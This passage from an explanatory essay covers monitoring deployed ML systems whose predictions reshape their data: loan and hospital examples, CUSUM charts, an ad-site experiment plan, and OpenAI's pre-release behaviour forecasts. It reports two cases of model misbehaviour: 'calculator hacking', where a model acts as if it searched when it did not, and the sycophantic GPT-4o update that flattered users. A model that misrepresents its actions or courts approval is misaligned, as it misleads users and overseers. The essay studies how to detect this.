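Another way to find the cause is to change the system's decisions on a schedule and see whether the data follow. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, built a detector that does this. Applied to loan applications, it would work as follows:

1. Divide applicants into bands, for example by income. Approve everyone in some bands and reject everyone in the others, whatever the model predicts.
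2. After a fixed number of applications, swap the approved and rejected bands.
3. For each period, measure how the mix of applications changed between its beginning and its end.
4. Test whether applications grew more in bands where the lender was giving the answer that attracts more of them.

A recession could change the mix of applicants, but it would be unlikely to reverse each time the lender swapped the bands.

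In simulations with 100,000 records each, the detector usually found reactions unless they were weak or the periods were too short. A standard detector that monitors the inputs also did well when paired with a model that provoked a reaction, but it can't distinguish a reaction from an outside change. Another standard detector, which raises an alarm when prediction errors rise, missed the reaction in every experiment. In these simulations, the reaction tended to make cases easier to predict, so the error rate fell.

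The new detector has weaknesses too. When there was no reaction, it raised a false alarm in up to 20 per cent of runs, although each of its statistical tests used a 1 per cent threshold. It also failed on credit-card data in which only 0.17 per cent of cases were fraudulent. Gower-Winter and colleagues had no real data with a known reaction, so they added artificial reactions to existing datasets.

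The main practical obstacle is that the method requires deliberately wrong decisions, which would be hard to justify for loans and harder still for medical treatment. Alternating between showing two and five ads is less harmful, but each period would have to last months for users' attention to adapt.

### When low error is a bad sign

When an ordinary model handled some of the cases in the simulations, it could quickly push the incoming data to a stable state. The data then stopped changing, so there was no drift left to detect. Gower-Winter and colleagues conclude that monitoring has to detect the reaction before the data stabilizes.

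Low prediction error may therefore mean only that the system has settled on a stable but poor policy, as the ad website did when its engineers refitted their simulator to logs from five ads. To check for this, the engineers have to compare the site's results with those of people on a different policy, because measuring the prediction error more accurately would only confirm the forecast.

High error can be equally misleading. Suppose a hospital model correctly predicts that 400 of 1,000 patients will be readmitted if nobody intervenes. In response, doctors follow up all 1,000 patients, and only 100 are readmitted. The forecast now looks four times too high because the follow-up prevented 300 readmissions. If engineers retrain the model on these records without allowing for the follow-up, it will predict a risk of only 10 per cent. Doctors will then stop following up, and readmissions will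 return to 400.

Boeken and colleagues define the retraining effect as the difference in average outcome between a retrained model and its predecessor. In this example, the retrained model fits its latest data better but causes 300 more readmissions per 1,000 patients. Few developers seem to check for such effects. Boeken and colleagues cite a review of medical AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration approved between 2015 and 2020, which found hardly any evaluations after deployment.

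### Monitoring a model that changes treatment

In *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) examined how a hospital could monitor a readmission model like this one. Their model predicts each patient's risk with and without a follow-up appointment. Once doctors trust it, they give most high-risk patients an appointment. The few they send home without one may be at lower risk than the model predicts, so the hospital can't judge the no-follow-up predictions from those patients' outcomes alone.

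One remedy is to give more weight to patients who went without follow-up but resemble those who usually get it, as Huang and colleagues did with rarely logged ratings. This works if the records contain everything that influenced both the doctors' choice and the patient's risk, which the hospital can't verify. As doctors come to trust an accurate model, they may also follow up almost every high-risk patient, leaving almost none to weight.

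The hospital can then track the model with a CUSUM chart, a running total long used in factory quality control. In simplified form, it is

*C*(*t*) = max over *j* of Σ (*c* − correct*ᵢ*), summed from patient *j* to patient *t*,

where *c* is the lowest acceptable share of correct predictions and correct*ᵢ* is 1 if the prediction for patient *i* was right and 0 if it was wrong. Taking the maximum over *j* allows for a decline that could have started at any time. If *c* is 0.8 and accuracy falls to 0.7, the total rises by about 0.1 per patient, so it takes roughly 100 patients to reach an alarm limit of 10.

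Feng and colleagues compared a naive chart, which ignores the doctors' choices, with six charts that allow for them. They simulated 12 situations in which the model's predictions became wrong after 500 patients. When the change affected all patients, the naive chart detected it fastest, partly because doctors' response to the model had lowered the model's accuracy figures before the predictions became wrong. In other situations the naive chart was among the slowest.

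The most reliable charts tracked whether the predicted risks were overconfident in any of several patient groups. These charts needed no weights, and they worked about as well with ordinary records as with randomised ones. For the weighted charts, randomising treatment sped up detection when predictions went wrong for patients with follow-up, but slowed it for those without. Most patients normally went without follow-up, and randomising reduced the number who did.

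The researchers therefore consider ordinary records a reasonable choice for this model, but they did not test what happens when doctors act on information missing from the records. Their charts also monitor whether the model's predictions are right, not whether using it helps patients. They note that measuring this benefit would require a different randomised design.

### Comparing live use with the simulation

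Engineers who trained a policy in a simulator can compare the states that occur in the live system with those the simulator predicted. On the ad website, a simulator that holds attention at 1 predicts that 8 per cent of people who view ten pages with five ads each will click on nothing. The real share would be 12 per cent after two weeks and 37 per cent in the long run. With 10,000 such visits, the difference at two weeks would be far too large to be due to chance, although average clicks would still look excellent. The comparison covers only recorded states, and engineers need a control group to rule out outside causes.

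OpenAI has begun to forecast how its language models will behave after launch, and it can check these forecasts in a similar way. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took recorded ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's last reply, and had a new model write a replacement. They used another model to count instances of 20 kinds of bad behaviour in the replacements, and repeated the count on live conversations after launch. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5-series models from August 2025 to March 2026.

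OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the forecasts for these models were off by a median factor of 1.5. But for GPT-5.4, they were no better overall than assuming each behaviour would stay as common as it was with the previous model. The forecasts were closer than that assumption for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose frequency changed by at least half, but a developer doesn't know before launch which behaviours will change that much.

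The largest miss was "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the live rate was 35.2. To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues compared three rates:

- the new model's rate on the old model's conversations, which was the forecast
- the new model's rate when they replayed conversations from its own deployment
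- the new model's live rate.

The difference between the first two comes from changes in the conversations, including any caused by users adapting to the new model. The difference between the last two comes from the replay's failure to reproduce the live system, which is a fitting error. The replay caused most of the large errors. With a perfect replay, the worst remaining forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5.

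This is moderately good evidence that users' reactions had little effect on these counts when the two models were similar. It doesn't cover reactions to a very different model, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge. They also regenerated only one reply at a time, so the simulation couldn't show how a user would respond to the new model's answer or how the user's habits would change over several months.

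Their live counts also show why a before-and-after comparison can mislead. For the typical behaviour, the rate varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next. Other updates that OpenAI made during those periods may have caused some of this variation.

### Short-term measures and the GPT-4o update

Few firms can wait months before every decision, so many rely on short-term measures that predict long-term results, like the score Hohnhold and colleagues built for Google's ad experiments. Such a measure works only while its relation to the long-term result holds. Suppose the ad website's past experiments changed the ranking of ads but not their number, and 80 per cent of the first week's gain in clicks usually lasted. The five-ad page gains 138 per cent in its first week, so this rule would predict a lasting gain of about 110 per cent, but the true figure is zero.

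In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. The update had passed most of its short-term tests, but it made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model also encouraged anger and impulsive actions.

The offline tests, including tests of behaviour, had generally looked good. In small A/B tests, the users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none explicitly reported sycophancy, and no test in the launch process measured it. OpenAI decided to trust the positive signals from users.

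The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April the company knew something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

One likely cause was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward that had limited sycophancy. The A/B tests also used this kind of rating as one of their measures. A model trained to win approval will tend to do well on a test that measures approval, so the tests were weaker evidence than they seemed.

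OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. That may be right, but the problem became obvious within three days, too soon for slow changes in habits to explain it. A longer A/B test with the same measures might still have looked good. Neither post gives the test results, so outsiders can't tell how strong the positive signals were.

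OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, let problems such as deception or a bad personality block a launch even when A/B results are good, and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned an early trial phase for volunteers in some cases. In the earlier post, it promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback. The posts contain no evidence about how well these commitments worked.

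### Effects that spread between users

A holdout can mislead when one group's treatment affects the other, which statisticians call interference. Suppose the ad website's advertisers have fixed budgets that pay for 1,000 clicks a day, and the site always uses up those budgets. The engineers show half the visitors more ads. That half makes 600 of the paid clicks, leaving 400 for the other half, so the new version appears to bring 50 per cent more clicks. If the site launches it for everyone, the budgets will still pay for only 1,000 clicks a day.

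A staged rollout can reveal this, because the holdout's clicks will fall as more visitors get the new version, even though the holdout's pages haven't changed. The site could also give each group its own share of every advertiser's budget, so that neither could use up the other's share.

Experiments that randomise users miss advertisers' reactions. Randomising whole regions can reveal them, because local advertisers then deal with only one version, but it leaves few units to compare. If revenue growth normally has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points across regions, comparing ten regions with ten others gives a standard error of 2.2 percentage points, however many people live in them.

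National advertisers and rival websites operate in every region, so even this design would miss their reactions. The firm can then only compare results over time with a forecast and allow for a wide margin of error.

### Official guidance

In March 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a report on monitoring AI systems after deployment. NIST (2026) drew on three workshops and a literature review, and found repeated calls for more guidance on methods such as field studies and incident tracking. The report presents its findings as gaps, barriers and open questions, so it is more a research agenda than a set of instructions.

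Mondaq's legal commentary *Monitoring AI Systems in Production* concludes from the report that no validated methods or agreed measures exist for monitoring AI systems in use. It also notes that the European Union's AI Act introduces binding rules on monitoring after launch. For now, each firm has to work out and justify its own plan.

### A monitoring plan for the ad website

The earlier sensitivity analysis favoured showing most visitors three ads, with smaller groups on four and five. Suppose the site has a million registered visitors, spread evenly over 20 regions. An average visitor views ten pages a week and, with two ads a page, clicks once. The engineers could randomly divide the visitors as follows:

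| Group | Visitors | Ads per page | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five whole regions | 250,000 | 2 | Reveal how local advertisers react |
| Holdout in the other 15 regions | 50,000 | 2 | Separate visitors' reaction from outside changes |
| Main group | 650,000 | 3 | Receive the new policy |
| Test group | 25,000 | 4 | Show whether a fourth ad would help |
| Test group | 25,000 | 5 | Measure the reaction to a large change |

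The main measure is clicks per assigned visitor per week, counting visitors who never return as zero. The engineers should also track visits per person and clicks per ad, which is the most direct measure of attention. They should compare revenue between regions, since advertisers may react by changing their prices. A short satisfaction survey would also help, because clicks don't show how visitors feel about the extra ads.

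If weekly clicks vary between visitors with a standard deviation of 2, the difference between the main group and the holdout has a standard error of about 0.009 clicks, or 0.9 per cent. The experiment would then probably detect a true difference of 2.6 per cent or more. The comparison between regions is much less precise, with a standard error of about 2.6 per cent.

The experiment should run for at least 28 weeks. If attention moves half of the remaining way to its new level every 30 days, only about 1 per cent of the adjustment would then be left. The engineers don't know this speed in advance, so they should extend the experiment if any group's gain over the holdout in the last four weeks differs by more than three percentage points from its gain in the four weeks before. Pandora's listeners took 12 to 15 months to settle, so 15 months is a sensible upper limit.

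The engineers should write down the conditions for returning to two ads before the launch, when nobody yet has a good first week to defend:

1. In the first week, only 1 per cent of visitors get the new version. If their pages fail to load noticeably more often, the system switches them back automatically.
2. On day 60, the main group should have between 16 and 39 per cent more clicks than the holdout. This is the forecast if each extra ad lowers long-run attention by between 0.1 and 0.3. If the gain is clearly below 16 per cent, the site returns to two ads.
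3. Every four weeks, the engineers compare visits per person. If the main group's visits are clearly more than 2 per cent below the holdout's, the site returns to two ads. To limit false alarms from repeated checks, each check has at most a 0.5 per cent chance of raising one, or 3.5 per cent over seven checks.
4. At the end, the site keeps three ads only if the long-run gain in clicks is clearly above 5 per cent and revenue in the three-ad regions hasn't fallen behind.

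The day-60 rule can catch a bad policy while its results still look good. If each extra ad actually lowers attention by 0.4, three ads will eventually bring 10 per cent fewer clicks than two. On day 60 they still bring 5 per cent more, but this is far below the forecast range. If visitors adapt more slowly than expected, a bad policy can pass the rule, so a pass is no reason to end the experiment early.

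Returning to two ads will also look like a mistake at first. In the same example, clicks per page drop from 0.105 to 0.07 on the day of the switch, because visitors are still ignoring ads, and recover only to 0.085 after 30 days. The engineers should therefore judge the rollback by whether clicks per page climb back towards the holdout's 0.10, and keep the holdout running until they do.
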